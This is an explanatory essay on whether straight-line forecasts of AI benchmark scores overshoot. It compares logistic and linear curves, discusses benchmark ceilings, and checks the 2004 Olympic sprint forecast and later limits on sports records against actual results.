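# Do straight-line forecasts of AI benchmark scores overshoot? Sprint times, saturating curves and the choice between them

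## Straight lines, S-curves and ceilings

Linear extrapolation forecasts a quantity by fitting a straight line to its past values and continuing the line. People have applied it to winning times in athletics and to the test scores of AI models. Nobody will run 100 metres in zero seconds, and no model can solve more than 100% of a test, so a straight line through past results must eventually fail. But a forecast is about particular years, so a forecaster needs to know whether the line will fail within those years, and in which direction.

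A straight-line forecast can overshoot, predicting more progress than happens, or undershoot, predicting less. Most people expect it to overshoot, giving a sprint time that is too low or a test score that is too high. The usual example is a 2004 forecast that extended straight lines through Olympic sprint times and predicted that women would outrun men in 2156. Which error to expect depends on the true curve and on where along it the forecast is made.

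### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually by the percentage they solve. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI runs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns zero. Tier 4, the hardest part, has 43 problems. Two are public, and Epoch normally reports scores on the other 41, so each problem counts for about 2.4 percentage points.

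Scores like this have a fixed minimum and maximum, and they are noisy. For a model that solves a share s of n tasks, the usual standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). At 80% on 500 tasks, that is 1.8 percentage points, so a gain of a point or two between models may be due to chance.

### Four curves

In the formulas below, y is the quantity and t is time in years.

- Straight line: y = a + bt, where a is the value at time zero and b is the gain per year.
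- Exponential: y = a·e^(gt), where a is the value at time zero and g is the growth rate. The quantity doubles every 0.69/g years.
- Exponential approach to a limit: y = L − (L − a)·e^(−rt), where L is the limit, a is the value at time zero and r is the rate at which the remaining gap closes.
- Logistic curve: y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, k is the rate and m is the date of the midpoint, at which y is half of L.

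The exponential approach and the logistic are both saturating curves, meaning that progress slows as they near a limit. The exponential approach slows from the start. It can also describe decreasing quantities such as sprint times, where a is above L and the curve falls towards L. The logistic, also called a sigmoid, is S-shaped. It grows almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point, m, and then levels off.

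An exponential is an awkward choice for a percentage because it keeps accelerating past 100%. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* works through four charts in which Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, had fitted exponentials to benchmark scores. On one of them, GDPval, which compares AI work with that of human experts, the fitted curve doubled every 237 days, stood at 87% in early March 2026 and was due to pass 100% around 21 April. The post argues correctly that S-shaped logistic curves suit the charts better, but it then takes the S-shape as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly. That doesn't follow, because any score capped at 100% must slow down near the cap, however fast the models are improving.

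### Four things called a ceiling

Strictly, a ceiling is the value that a saturating curve approaches but never passes. People use the word for at least four different things, and confusing them can make a forecast badly wrong.

The top of the scale is the easy case. It is 100% by definition, and everyone knows it before the first model takes the test. (The bottom needs more care. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing already earns 25%.)

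Faulty test items can set a practical ceiling below the maximum score. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, and a model solves a task only if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, most often tests that reject correct solutions. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions. The faulty tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark, which would put the practical ceiling near 84% (calculated from the audit; OpenAI gives no such figure). The best score had risen slowly from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so models seemed to be held back by this ceiling.

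But models could exceed that ceiling. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled release notes that named the parameter the hidden tests required. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, so a forecaster who had fitted a curve with its ceiling at 84% would have undershot by about ten points. The score alone doesn't show how much of the excess is due to skill and how much to memory of the published fixes.

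On another benchmark, wrong labels did not cap the scores. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a benchmark in which models sort scanned documents into categories, and estimates that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. A model that always named the true category should therefore score about 89.5%, but one model has scored 98.8%. The audit concludes that a model with such a high score reproduces most of the wrong labels. About 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data, so a model could recall an answer instead of working it out.

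Correcting errors in a benchmark can also change its practical ceiling. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set. Scores from the old and new versions shouldn't be fitted with a single curve.

Human expert performance is a reference mark that AI can pass, so treating it as a ceiling would be misleading. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, rescales scores so that the human baseline equals 100% and a model scoring 105% is 5% better than the baseline. The best models already meet or exceed that baseline on several long-running tests, including ImageNet (recognising images) and MMLU (questions from many academic subjects). On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the best model in the survey solved 66.3%, within six points of human performance. That puts the human level at roughly 72%,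 and nothing about the test prevents models from scoring higher. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) makes the same point about optimisation problems, where people have set a baseline but a better solution may still exist.

Human physiology must set a physical limit on the time for 100 metres, well above zero seconds, but forecasters have to estimate it, either from what is known about the body or from the same race results that the curve is supposed to explain. With a percentage score, at least the top of the scale is known.

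A flat stretch in the scores is easy to misread. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the top models and their scores approach the highest level observed so far. If the top models' scores bunch together below that level, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated and notes that a new kind of model can start scores rising again. On the paper's numerical index, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks were highly saturated. But the index measures only how close together the top five scores are, so the 29 may include some stagnated benchmarks. Reaching human level doesn't count as saturation under the paper's definition, because models at that level may still differ measurably.

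### Which way the line misses

Suppose a benchmark score follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and a rate k. At a score of y, the curve climbs at k·y·(1 − y/100) points per year. If a forecaster measures today's pace exactly and assumes it will continue, the forecast is the curve's tangent, the straight line through today's score with the same slope as the curve there.

At the midpoint the score is 50 and the slope is 25k points per year, so the tangent reaches 100 after 2/k years. The curve is then at 100/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 88, so the line overshoots by about 12 points.

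At a score of 5, the slope is only 4.75k, so the tangent would take 45/(4.75k), or about 9.5/k years, to reach 50. The curve reaches 50 after about 2.9/k years, when the line is still at 19, so this time the line undershoots by 31 points.

For example, if k is 1 per year, a score takes about 4.4 years to climb from 10% to 90%, and two-year forecasts come out as follows.

| Score today | Tangent, two years on | Curve, two years on | Error of the line |
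|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.5 | 28.0 | 13.5 points too low |
| 20 | 52.0 | 64.9 | 12.9 points too low |
| 50 | 100.0 | 88.1 | 11.9 points too high |
| 80 | 112.0 | 96.7 | 15.3 points too high |

Scores can't exceed 100%, and capping the 112% forecast there cuts the last error to about 3 points. The undershoot is harder to fix. The line that starts from 5 overtakes the curve only after almost 20 years, when the curve has already been above 99% for about 12.

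Forecasters fit lines to past results, and on the lower half of an S-curve, scores rose more slowly in the past than they do now. This makes the undershoot worse and delays the overshoot. With k = 1 again, a line through the score two years before the midpoint (11.9) and the score at the midpoint (50) reaches 88.1 two years after the midpoint, exactly where the curve is. The line overshoots only after that, even though the curve starts to slow at the midpoint.

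Whether a straight-line forecast is too high or too low therefore depends on where along the S-curve it is made. If the ceiling is 100%, the score shows the position, so 5% is early and 80% is late. If the ceiling is unknown, so is the position, and early results cannot determine it.

### Straight on which scale?

So far, "straight" has meant straight in percentage points. A trend that is straight on one scale is usually curved on another.

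Log-odds are the logarithm of the share solved divided by the share not solved, ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6, so going from 90% to 99% is a slightly larger step than going from 50% to 90%. On this scale a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% becomes the straight line k(t − m). Extrapolating linearly in log-odds therefore means fitting an S-curve to the scores.

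Say a score rose from 50% to 70% over the past year. A straight line in percentage points gives 90% next year and an impossible 110% the year after. A straight line in log-odds gives 84% and then 93%.

Task length provides another scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is estimated to succeed half the time. If the horizon grew from one hour to three over the past year, a straight line in hours gives five hours next year and seven the year after, while a straight line in the logarithm of hours gives nine and then 27. To convert a horizon into a benchmark score, the forecaster has to know how long the benchmark's tasks are. A model with a 27-hour horizon might solve nearly all of a test of one-hour tasks but very little of a test of month-long projects.

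These scales are related. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as a logistic function of a model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, which makes the log-odds of the score a straight line in capability. The paper also reports that capability estimated from many benchmarks together tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The log-odds of a single benchmark typically fit less closely: R² was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and the median was 0.62 over the 18 benchmarks with enough data. So steady progress on one scale can go with roughly steady progress on another, but straight lines in percentage points, in log-odds and in the logarithm of the time horizon are three different forecasts.

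Forecasters have some standard tools for choosing between such forecasts. A backtest fits a curve to the data up to some past date and scores its forecasts against the later data. A useful curve should at least beat the no-change forecast, which repeats the latest result. An information criterion, such as AIC or BIC, scores a curve on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter, so that a three-parameter logistic curve doesn't score better than a two-parameter line merely because it can bend.

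## The 2004 Olympic sprint forecast and its results so far

The forecast that women would outrun men in 2156 comes from a one-page paper in *Nature*, *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?* (2004), by Andrew Tatem, Carlos Guerra, Peter Atkinson and Simon Hay. In HealthDay's *Women Will Outsprint Men at 100 Meters -- Maybe*, Tatem recalled that the group had been estimating the burden of malaria in Kenya and got talking about the coming Olympics. Five more Games have taken place since then, enough to compare the paper's straight-line forecasts with actual results.

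### Two lines through a century of finals

The data were the winning times in Olympic 100-metre finals up to 2004, starting in 1900 for men and in 1928 for women, whose race was first held that year. Retellings often call them world records, but unlike records, winning times can rise from one Games to the next. Each Games adds only one time per sex, and the world wars prevented some Games, so there are 24 times for men and 18 for women.

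Tatem and colleagues plotted the winning times in seconds against the calendar year and fitted one straight line for men and another for women. They also tried a range of curves, but found no evidence that the extra parameters improved the fit significantly. The men's line accounted for about 88% of the variation in winning times (r² = 0.882) and the women's for about 79% (r² = 0.789). They concluded that neither sex showed any sign of reaching a plateau.

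That conclusion goes further than the test allows. With 18 noisy points, a significance test can easily miss a gentle bend, and a high r² doesn't rule one out, since a straight line also fits a slightly curved trend well. It also isn't clear what the test was. Calling Bullshit's *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, a case study from a website about misleading uses of data, could not work out the procedure.

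For the 2008 Games in Beijing, the lines gave 9.73 ± 0.144 seconds for men and 10.57 ± 0.232 seconds for women. For 2156 they gave 8.098 seconds for men and 8.079 for women, the first Games at which the women's time would be lower. Anyone can recover the slopes from these four values:

- Men: (9.73 − 8.098)/148 ≈ 0.0110 seconds per year.
- Women: (10.57 − 8.079)/148 ≈ 0.0168 seconds per year.

In 2008 the women's line was 0.84 seconds above the men's, and the gap was closing by 0.0058 seconds per year. At that rate the lines cross after about 145 years, shortly after the 2152 Games, so 2156 is the first Games in which the women's predicted time is faster than the men's.

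The crossing date depends on the difference between two similar slopes, so a small error in either slope moves it a long way. If the women's slope were 0.0158 seconds per year instead of 0.0168, the crossing would come some 30 years later. Tatem and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by simulating many pairs of lines compatible with the data, and got a 95% interval from 2064 to 2788. With the 2008 gap held at 0.84 seconds, it would have to close by 0.015 seconds per year to reach zero in 2064, and by 0.001 seconds per year to reach zero in 2788. Tatem and colleagues don't mention that if the men's line held until 2788, the winner would run 100 metres in about 1.1 seconds, or roughly 320 kilometres per hour.

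The paper states that its analysis ignores timing accuracy, differences in conditions, national boycotts, and legal and illegal stimulants. Some researchers held that doping had sped up women's progress and that testing had then slowed it, but the paper reports no evidence of this in the winning times. It also cites the argument that women might keep gaining because only a minority of the world's women had ever had the chance to compete.

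It is hard to tell how seriously Tatem and his colleagues meant the forecast. Tatem called it a purely academic exercise in Scientific American's *Data Trends Suggest Women Will Outrun Men in 2156*, and said the group had decided to "throw caution to the wind". Calling Bullshit suggests it may have been a tongue-in-cheek comment on the dangers of extrapolation. But the University of Southampton's press release, *Women tracking men in the 100 metre sprint* (2004), presents the forecast seriously. In it, Atkinson says there is "no denying" that women are closing the gap, while Tatem concedes that nobody knows how low the times could go.

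### The objections

The best-known reply is a letter to *Nature* by the statistician Kenneth Rice, *Sprint research runs into a credibility gap* (2004). Rice pointed out that, by the same analysis, "times of less than zero seconds will be recorded" in about 2636. The women's line above starts at 10.57 seconds in 2008 and falls by 0.0168 seconds a year, so it reaches zero around that year, and the men's line does so around 2890. Calling Bullshit, which reprints the letter, also extends the men's line back to the first ancient Olympics in 776 BC, where it gives a winning time of about 40 seconds.

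Rice's argument doesn't show that the line had failed by 2008, or even that it will have failed by 2156. Calling Bullshit concludes that any model should keep times above zero, which is correct and rules out a straight line in seconds, but is a weak constraint. Times that fall by a fixed percentage each year also satisfy it, and they form a straight line in the logarithm of the time. If they have the same values and slopes in 2008 as Tatem's lines, they fall by about 0.113% a year for men and 0.159% for women. Up to 2024 they differ from Tatem's lines by less than 0.004 seconds, and they still cross, around 2188, at about 7.9 seconds. A forecaster could therefore accept everything in Rice's letter and still predict that women will overtake men.

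Ruling out the crossing itself requires an argument about human physiology. De Koning, Seiler and Foster made one in a 2005 conference abstract, which San Diego State University's *Female 100 m Times Will Not Surpass Male Times* summarises. They simulated a sprint using the power a runner produces and the power lost, for example, to friction and to speeding up and slowing down the limbs. In this model, sprint time and power are not proportional. To run 8.08 seconds, women would have to double their power output and men would have to raise theirs by more than 50%. The researchers judged that neither sex could add enough muscle to do it.

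In 2004, Yuliya Nesterenko won the women's race in 10.93 seconds and Justin Gatlin won the men's in 9.85. Running 8.08 seconds would take an average speed 35% above Nesterenko's and 22% above Gatlin's, and the power needed rises much faster than the speed. This is a better argument than Rice's because it already applies at the crossing, well before the absurd times of the 27th century. But it doesn't undermine the near-term forecast, which required the men's winner in 2008 to be only 1.2% faster than Gatlin.

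Only one objection bears on the next few Games, and it came from Weia Reinboud, who held the world high-jump record for women over 50. In another letter to *Nature*, Reinboud argued that one winning time per Games is too little data, and that averaging the ten best performances each year would use 40 results for every one and show a clear bend. Another argument was that a whole sport should improve the way an athlete does in training. Going from two sessions a week to three helps a lot, but each further session helps less.

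At-a-Lanta's *Progression in Athletics?*, Reinboud's own later analysis, shows what the fuller data look like. After adding 0.24 seconds to hand-timed results to make them comparable with electronic ones, Reinboud found that the men's times had fallen almost in a straight line since about 1940. The women's times bend around 1985, much as results in the high jump and shot put do. The analysis then fits straight lines separately to the years before and after the bend:

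| Years fitted | Men's and women's lines cross in | Time at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1984 | 2068 | 8.06 seconds |
| 1985–2004 | 1791 | 11.36 seconds |

A crossing in 1791 means that the lines have been moving apart ever since, so after 1985 men were improving faster than women. A forecaster using only those years would have predicted a slowly widening gap. The split at 1985 is arbitrary, as noted in the analysis for the shot put, and choosing a break point after seeing the data can make a bend look sharper than it is. But drug testing became stricter at about that time and steroids have an especially strong effect on women, which gives an independent explanation for a change around 1985. *Expanding the Gap*, a study of sex differences in running, suggests that the narrow gap in sprints in the 1980s may have been due to doping before random testing began in 1989.

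This also explains how Tatem and colleagues could miss the bend in the women's times. Only five of those times came after 1985, each from a single race. If Reinboud was right, the women's line should have predicted times that were too fast from the first Games onwards, and the men's line should have been more accurate. None of the four authors seems to have answered the letters in print, so the remaining evidence has to come from later race results.

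### The lines against the results

Tatem and colleagues published a forecast for 2008 but none for the Games between then and 2156, so the forecasts for those Games are calculated from the slopes of the two lines. The table below compares the winning times with the two lines and with a forecast of no change from 2004 (9.85 seconds for men and 10.93 for women). All the errors were calculated for this report from the published figures.

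The men's times up to Tokyo are from Nakamura's *2024 Olympic Games Statistics* (2024), and the men's Paris time is from World Athletics' *100 Metres men* (2024). The women's Beijing time is from an article on The Conversation, the Tokyo time is the Olympic record in Purohit's *Olympics 100m champions*, and the Paris time is from World Athletics' *Alfred storms to historic 100m win at Paris 2024 Olympics* (2024). The women's London and Rio times are the official results. Errors marked "too low" are overshoots.

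| Games | Line (s) | Winning time (s) | Error of the line | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | | | | |
| Beijing 2008 | 9.73 | 9.69 | 0.04 too high | 0.16 too high |
| London 2012 | 9.69 | 9.63 | 0.06 too high | 0.22 too high |
| Rio 2016 | 9.64 | 9.81 | 0.17 too low | 0.04 too high |
| Tokyo 2020 | 9.60 | 9.80 | 0.20 too low | 0.05 too high |
| Paris 2024 | 9.55 | 9.79 | 0.24 too low | 0.06 too high |
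| *Average size of error* | | | *0.14* | *0.11* |
| **Women** | | | | |
| Beijing 2008 | 10.57 | 10.78 | 0.21 too low | 0.15 too high |
| London 2012 | 10.50 | 10.75 | 0.25 too low | 0.18 too high |
| Rio 2016 | 10.44 | 10.71 | 0.27 too low | 0.22 too high |
| Tokyo 2020 | 10.37 | 10.61 | 0.24 too low | 0.32 too high |
| Paris 2024 | 10.30 | 10.72 | 0.42 too low | 0.21 too high |
| *Average size of error* | | | *0.28* | *0.22* |

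(The Tokyo Games took place in 2021. Using that year instead of 2020 lowers the line by one or two hundredths of a second and leaves the averages as they are.)

The men's line predicted slightly too little improvement in 2008 and 2012 and has overshot by a growing margin since. The women's line has overshot at all five Games. For both men and women, the no-change forecast has been more accurate on average, and the lines beat it in only three of the ten races. That is a poor result for trends that explained 88% of the past variation in men's times and 79% in women's. All ten winners still ran faster than the 2004 champions, but usually by less than the lines predicted.

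The early success of the men's forecast owes a lot to Usain Bolt, who won in 2008, 2012 and 2016. The runners-up, according to Nakamura, finished in 9.89, 9.75 and 9.89 seconds. If Bolt had not competed and the others had run the same times, the men's line would also have overshot at every Games, by 0.16 seconds in Beijing. Reinboud's complaint about the size of the data set therefore applies to the scoring as much as to the original fit, because five finals per sex are few to judge a forecast by and one exceptional athlete can decide three of them.

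### Were the misses within the stated margins?

The women's miss of 0.21 seconds in 2008 lies inside the ± 0.232 that the paper gave. What the ± covers is unclear, since the main text doesn't define it, but the published figures are enough to work it out. For a straight line fitted to n results, the standard error of a forecast for year x is

s·√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

where s is the typical scatter of the results around the line, x̄ is the average year in the data and S is the sum of the squared distances of the years from that average. For the women's line, n is 18, x̄ is about 1969 and S is 9,352. The slope and the r² together imply a scatter of 0.21 seconds. For 2008 the formula gives 0.21 × 1.105, or 0.232 seconds, which is exactly the published figure. The same calculation for men gives 0.145, against a published 0.144.

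The ± figures appear to be one standard error, a range that should contain only about two in three results. A 95% interval for 2008 would be about ± 0.30 seconds for men and ± 0.49 for women. All ten results up to 2024 fall inside such 95% intervals, and Calling Bullshit also found that the results for 2008 to 2016 fell within the original model's intervals.

This is weak evidence for the lines, because almost any plausible winning time would have fallen inside the women's interval. That interval is about a second wide, and in 2008 it ran from 10.08 to 11.06 seconds, so it also contained the no-change forecast of 10.93. The direction of the errors is more informative, since eight of the ten are on the same side. But the five errors for each sex aren't independent, because they come from a single fitted line, and a line that is too low at one Games will probably be too low at the next.

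### Wrong level or wrong slope?

The women's line was already too low before the forecast began. Extended back from 2008 to 2004, it gives 10.64 seconds for Athens, but Nesterenko won in 10.93. That was the last result in the data, and it lay 0.29 seconds above the line. The average miss since then has been 0.28 seconds. Between 2004 and 2024 the women's winning time fell by 0.21 seconds, while the line fell by 0.34. So 0.29 seconds of the 0.42-second miss in Paris was already present in 2004, and only 0.13 came from a slope that was too steep.

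A line with the same slope that starts from the actual 2004 result misses the women's times by an average of only 0.06 seconds, much less than both the published line and the no-change forecast. For men, whose 2004 result was closer to the published line, the shifted line misses by 0.13 seconds, which is between the errors of the other two forecasts. The women's error is small partly because the starting point was convenient, since a faster winner in Athens would have lowered every forecast time. Still, it suggests that the women's forecast went wrong less because progress stopped than because Tatem and colleagues drew one line through the whole period since 1928, and the latest result was already well above that line. A bend like the one Reinboud described would produce this pattern.

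The slope of the men's forecast has been too steep. The winning time fell by only 0.06 seconds between Athens in 2004 and Paris in 2024, while the forecast line fell by 0.22 seconds. This is surprising because Reinboud found that the men's trend was straighter than the women's. Improvement may really have slowed, or there may just not have been a successor to Bolt yet.

### The gap between men and women

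The best-known part of the forecast concerned the gap between men's and women's times, and later results have not supported it either. The lines predicted that the gap would shrink from 0.84 seconds in 2008 to 0.75 in 2024. The actual gaps at the five Games were 1.09, 1.12, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.93 seconds. The lines missed by an average of 0.18 seconds, compared with 0.13 for a forecast that the gap would stay at its 2004 value of 1.08.

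The last three gaps between Olympic champions are smaller than the one in 2004, but larger samples don't show women catching up, even at a slower pace than Tatem and colleagues expected. *Expanding the Gap* compares the 20 fastest men and women of each year and finds that the difference over 100 metres stayed between 9.75% and 11% from 2001 to 2020. Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, finds that the gap between men's and women's world records is about the same as in 1990 in every Olympic running event from the 100 metres to the marathon.

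Rohrer also recalls a similar forecast from 1992, when two physiologists, Whipp and Ward, predicted in *Nature* that the gap between men's and women's records in many events would mostly disappear before 2020. The gap is still there. Tatem and colleagues cited their letter as the first to point out the strong linear trends.

Calling Bullshit refitted both lines after the Rio Games. The men's line hardly changed, but the women's became much flatter, and the point where they cross, when women are forecast to overtake men, moved eighty-some years later. The published slopes and the dates of the Games are enough to repeat the refit without the original data set. With results up to 2016, this reconstruction puts the crossing at about 2240, 87 years later than the original, which agrees with Calling Bullshit. Adding Tokyo and Paris moves it into the 2260s, more than a century later than the forecast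 made after Athens. The women's slope drops from 0.0168 to 0.0139 seconds per year and the men's from 0.0110 to 0.0103.

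## Saturating curves fitted to sports records

A curve with a limit never reaches the absurd sprint time of zero seconds, unlike the straight lines in the 2004 forecast. Several research groups fitted such curves to sports records in the years around 2004, and their predictions are now old enough to check in the same way.

### S-curves for running records

In *Are There Limits to Running World Records?* (2005), the sports scientists Alan Nevill and Greg Whyte fitted flattened S-curves (logistic curves) to world-record speeds in middle- and long-distance running. Records had improved slowly at the start of the 20th century, faster in the middle as the sport became professional, and slowly again towards the end. The S-curves fitted this pattern significantly better than straight lines. Nevill and Whyte concluded that men's records were within 1–3% of their limits, and that the women's 1,500-metre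 record of 3:50.46 might already be at its limit.

Faith Kipyegon ran 1,500 metres in 3:48.68 in 2025. Men's marathon times have also gone beyond the range Nevill and Whyte gave. The record in 2005 was 2:04:55, and a speed 3% higher would give about 2:01:15. In April 2026 Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30 in London, which World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026) describes as the first record-eligible marathon under two hours.

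The economists Kuper and Sterken (2006), in *Modelling the development of world records in running*, fitted a Gompertz curve to records in 16 events from the 100 metres to the marathon. This is a lopsided S-curve that, in its standard form, is steepest after about 37% of the total change instead of halfway. According to The Conversation, Kuper and Sterken forecast a men's 100-metre record of 9.71 seconds and a women's time of 10.17 for 2008, and put the men's ultimate limit at 9.55.

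The men's forecast was excellent, since the record at the end of 2008 was 9.69 seconds. The women's forecast was 0.32 seconds too low, because the record was still 10.49, as it had been since 1988. A no-change forecast would have been exactly right. Measured against the winning time in Beijing, 10.78, the women's curve was also much worse than the straight line of Tatem and colleagues. The curve was 0.61 seconds too low and the line 0.21, though this comparison is a little unfair to the curve because a world record is normally faster than an Olympic winning time.

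So a curve can level off eventually and still overshoot in the next few years. The way people collect record data may have contributed here. Florence Griffith Joyner took 0.27 seconds off the women's record in one race in 1988, and nobody has beaten that time since. A data set of only new records includes that sudden drop but not the 20 years without progress that followed.

### A limit for every event

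The most ambitious attempt to fit saturating curves to sports records is *The Citius End* (2008), by Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues at a sports research institute in Paris. They collected 3,263 world records set between 1896 and 2007, covering all 147 measurable Olympic events in athletics, swimming, cycling, speed skating and weightlifting.

1. Take the first three records in an event and fit a curve to them. Add the next record, fit the curve again, and keep going.
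2. After each fit, calculate the adjusted r², which is r² reduced slightly for each parameter. Where this value peaks, end the period and start a new one. Each period must last at least six years and contain at least three records.
3. Describe each period by an exponential approach to a limit, y = b + Δ·e^(−at′). Here b is the limit, a is the curvature, Δ is the first record of the period minus the last, and t′ runs from 0 at the first record to 1 at the last. The fit chooses a and b.
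4. Extend the curve of the latest period until it is within 0.05% of its limit. In the 100 metres, that is half a hundredth of a second. The researchers did this for 125 events, leaving out those with major changes to rules or equipment.
5. Repeat the forecast with 10,000 random draws of the parameters to get an interval.

This produced 363 periods, about two and a half per event. A typical period contained nine records and lasted 26 years. The mean adjusted r² was 0.91. Berthelot and colleagues concluded that records had risen from 75% of their limits in 1896 to 99% in 2007. They forecast that half of the records would be within 0.05% of their limits by 2027, with an interval from 2002 to 2120.

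Some of their evidence for a slowdown doesn't depend on the fitted curves. New records improved on old ones by an average of 2.4% in the first 30 years of the data and 1.0% in the last ten. The number of new records per event per year fell from 0.72 to 0.17 after 1971.

### What the good fit proves

Berthelot and colleagues write that their high r² values refute the linear model. That claim is too strong, because they chose the break points to make r² high. Almost any smooth curve will fit well if it can be restarted with new parameters whenever the fit gets worse. Fitting the 147 series took 216 such restarts, and adjusted r² does not penalize them. World records also move in only one direction, which makes them easy to fit with any curve that does the same. A fair test would have compared these fits with straight segments chosen by the same procedure, but the paper does not report one.

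The formula also tends to put the limit close to the last record, because it fixes Δ at the improvement already seen in the period. Suppose nine records come at equal intervals and each beats the previous one by the same amount, so that they form a straight line. Fitting the formula to them gives an r² of 0.92 and a limit almost exactly at the last record (own calculation). A good fit and a nearby limit can therefore both come from data with no bend. The real series did bend more than this on average, with a mean curvature of 3.0 against about 1.8 in the example, but the r² of 0.91 can't show how many of the series were levelling off.

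The forecasts also depend on the latest period being the last one. In the past, each curve described the records for about 26 years before a new one had to replace it, so a forecast 20 years ahead is likely to run into a new period in many events. Berthelot and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that periods that began only recently might leave more room for progress than their curves suggest.

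A 100-metre record at 99% of its limit can improve by about a tenth of a second. The men's record improved by only slightly more than that between 1991, when Carl Lewis ran 9.86, and 2007, when it stood at 9.74. The average uncertainty of the estimated limits was ±2.28%, more than twice the 1% that supposedly remained.

### Records or yearly top tens?

World records are an awkward measure of progress, because athletes would keep breaking them, though less and less often, even without improving. If each year's best result were a random draw from the same distribution, the chance of a new record would be one in ten in the tenth year and one in a hundred in the hundredth. *Statistics of records* calculates how much improvement to expect from this effect, and finds true progress in only 20–50% of the athletic disciplines it examines. The number of new records dropped too steeply after 1971 for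 this effect alone to explain, so progress probably did slow, but that doesn't show that the records were near a limit.

In reply to the sprint forecast, Weia Reinboud had recommended using the yearly top ten, which is a better measure because it doesn't depend on anyone breaking a record. *Has Athletic Performance Reached its Peak?* (Berthelot, Sedeaud and colleagues, 2015), a review by the same Paris group, draws on more than 40,000 top-ten performances in 70 running, field and swimming events. Most of the events had levelled off, though the review names the men's 100 metres and the marathon as events that might still have limited room to improve. *Are We Reaching the Limits of Homo sapiens?* (Marck, Antero and colleagues, 2017), also from the group, shows the top-ten marks in the 800 metres, high jump and shot put flattening since about 1980, for men and women.

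This is much stronger evidence of a plateau than the fitted curves of 2008, but it covers only the past few decades, and the two exceptions have turned out differently. Nobody has broken the men's 100-metre record since 2009. The marathon record has improved faster since 2014, falling 2.8% from 2:02:57 to 1:59:30, compared with 1.6% in the 11 years before 2014.

### Estimating a limit without a trend

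Extreme-value statistics can estimate the ultimate time from the distribution of very fast times, without fitting a curve to times by year. If many sprinters have run 9.9 seconds, fewer 9.8 and very few 9.7, the rate at which the counts fall gives an estimate of the time at which they reach zero.

In *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, Einmahl and He (2025) estimated ultimate records from up to five annual bests for each of 5,618 men and 2,528 women who competed between 1991 and 2023. They assume that every athlete has a fastest possible time, and they define the ultimate record as the lowest of these. The extreme-value index describes how quickly times become rarer as they get faster, and a negative value means that times have a lower limit. Using the fastest 5% of times, they estimated the index at about −0.20 for men and −0.17 for women.

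The next step is a linear extrapolation. If each time's rank (1 for the fastest, 2 for the next and so on) is raised to the power 0.20 for men or 0.17 for women and plotted against speed, the points lie close to a straight line. Extending this line to rank zero gives the limit, which for men is 37.72 kilometres per hour, or 9.54 seconds. Einmahl and He repeated the calculation with thresholds from 3% to 7% and took the median, which gave 9.56 seconds for men and 10.34 for women. With 95% confidence, the limits are no lower than 9.49 seconds for men and 10.20 for women.

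An estimate based on thousands of times should be less noisy than one based on a few dozen records, but it still depends on the sample and the method. Einmahl and Smeets' earlier *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory* used personal bests up to June 2008, before the Beijing Games, and found limits of 9.51 seconds for men and 10.33 for women. In 2012, Smeets included Usain Bolt's later times and put the men's limit at 9.36. The new estimate of 9.56 is 0.20 seconds slower than that and only 0.02 seconds faster than the current record. The method also gives no date for reaching the limit, so it can't replace a forecast for a particular year.

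### The published limits against later performances

The 2008 Paris estimate of the physiological limit for the men's 100 metres was 9.67 seconds, according to Afrik-News (2008). The record was then 9.74. Bolt ran 9.69 in Beijing that August and 9.58 in Berlin a year later, beating the estimated limit about 18 months after its publication.

Mark Denny, a Stanford researcher, published his estimates between Bolt's two records. *100 m World record could go as low as 9.48 s* reports his limit for men and corrected limits for women of 10.39 seconds in the 100 metres and a little over 2 hours 15 minutes in the marathon. Tigst Assefa beat that marathon limit in 2023, running 2:11:53. Ruth Chepngetich ran 2:09:56 a year later, before receiving a doping ban in 2025.

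| Estimate | Event | Limit | Later or current best | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuper and Sterken | Men's 100 m | 9.55 | 9.58 | 0.03 s left |
| Berthelot and colleagues, 2008 | Men's 100 m | 9.67 | 9.58 | Passed by 0.09 s |
| Einmahl and Smeets | Men's 100 m | 9.51 | 9.58 | 0.07 s left |
| Denny | Men's 100 m | 9.48 | 9.58 | 0.10 s left |
| Einmahl and He | Men's 100 m | 9.56 | 9.58 | 0.02 s left |
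| Nevill and Whyte | Women's 1,500 m | 3:50.46 | 3:48.68 | Passed by 1.8 s |
| Nevill and Whyte | Men's marathon | About 2:01:15 at the fastest | 1:59:30 | Passed by well over a minute |
| Denny | Women's marathon | About 2:15 | 2:11:53 | Passed by about three minutes |

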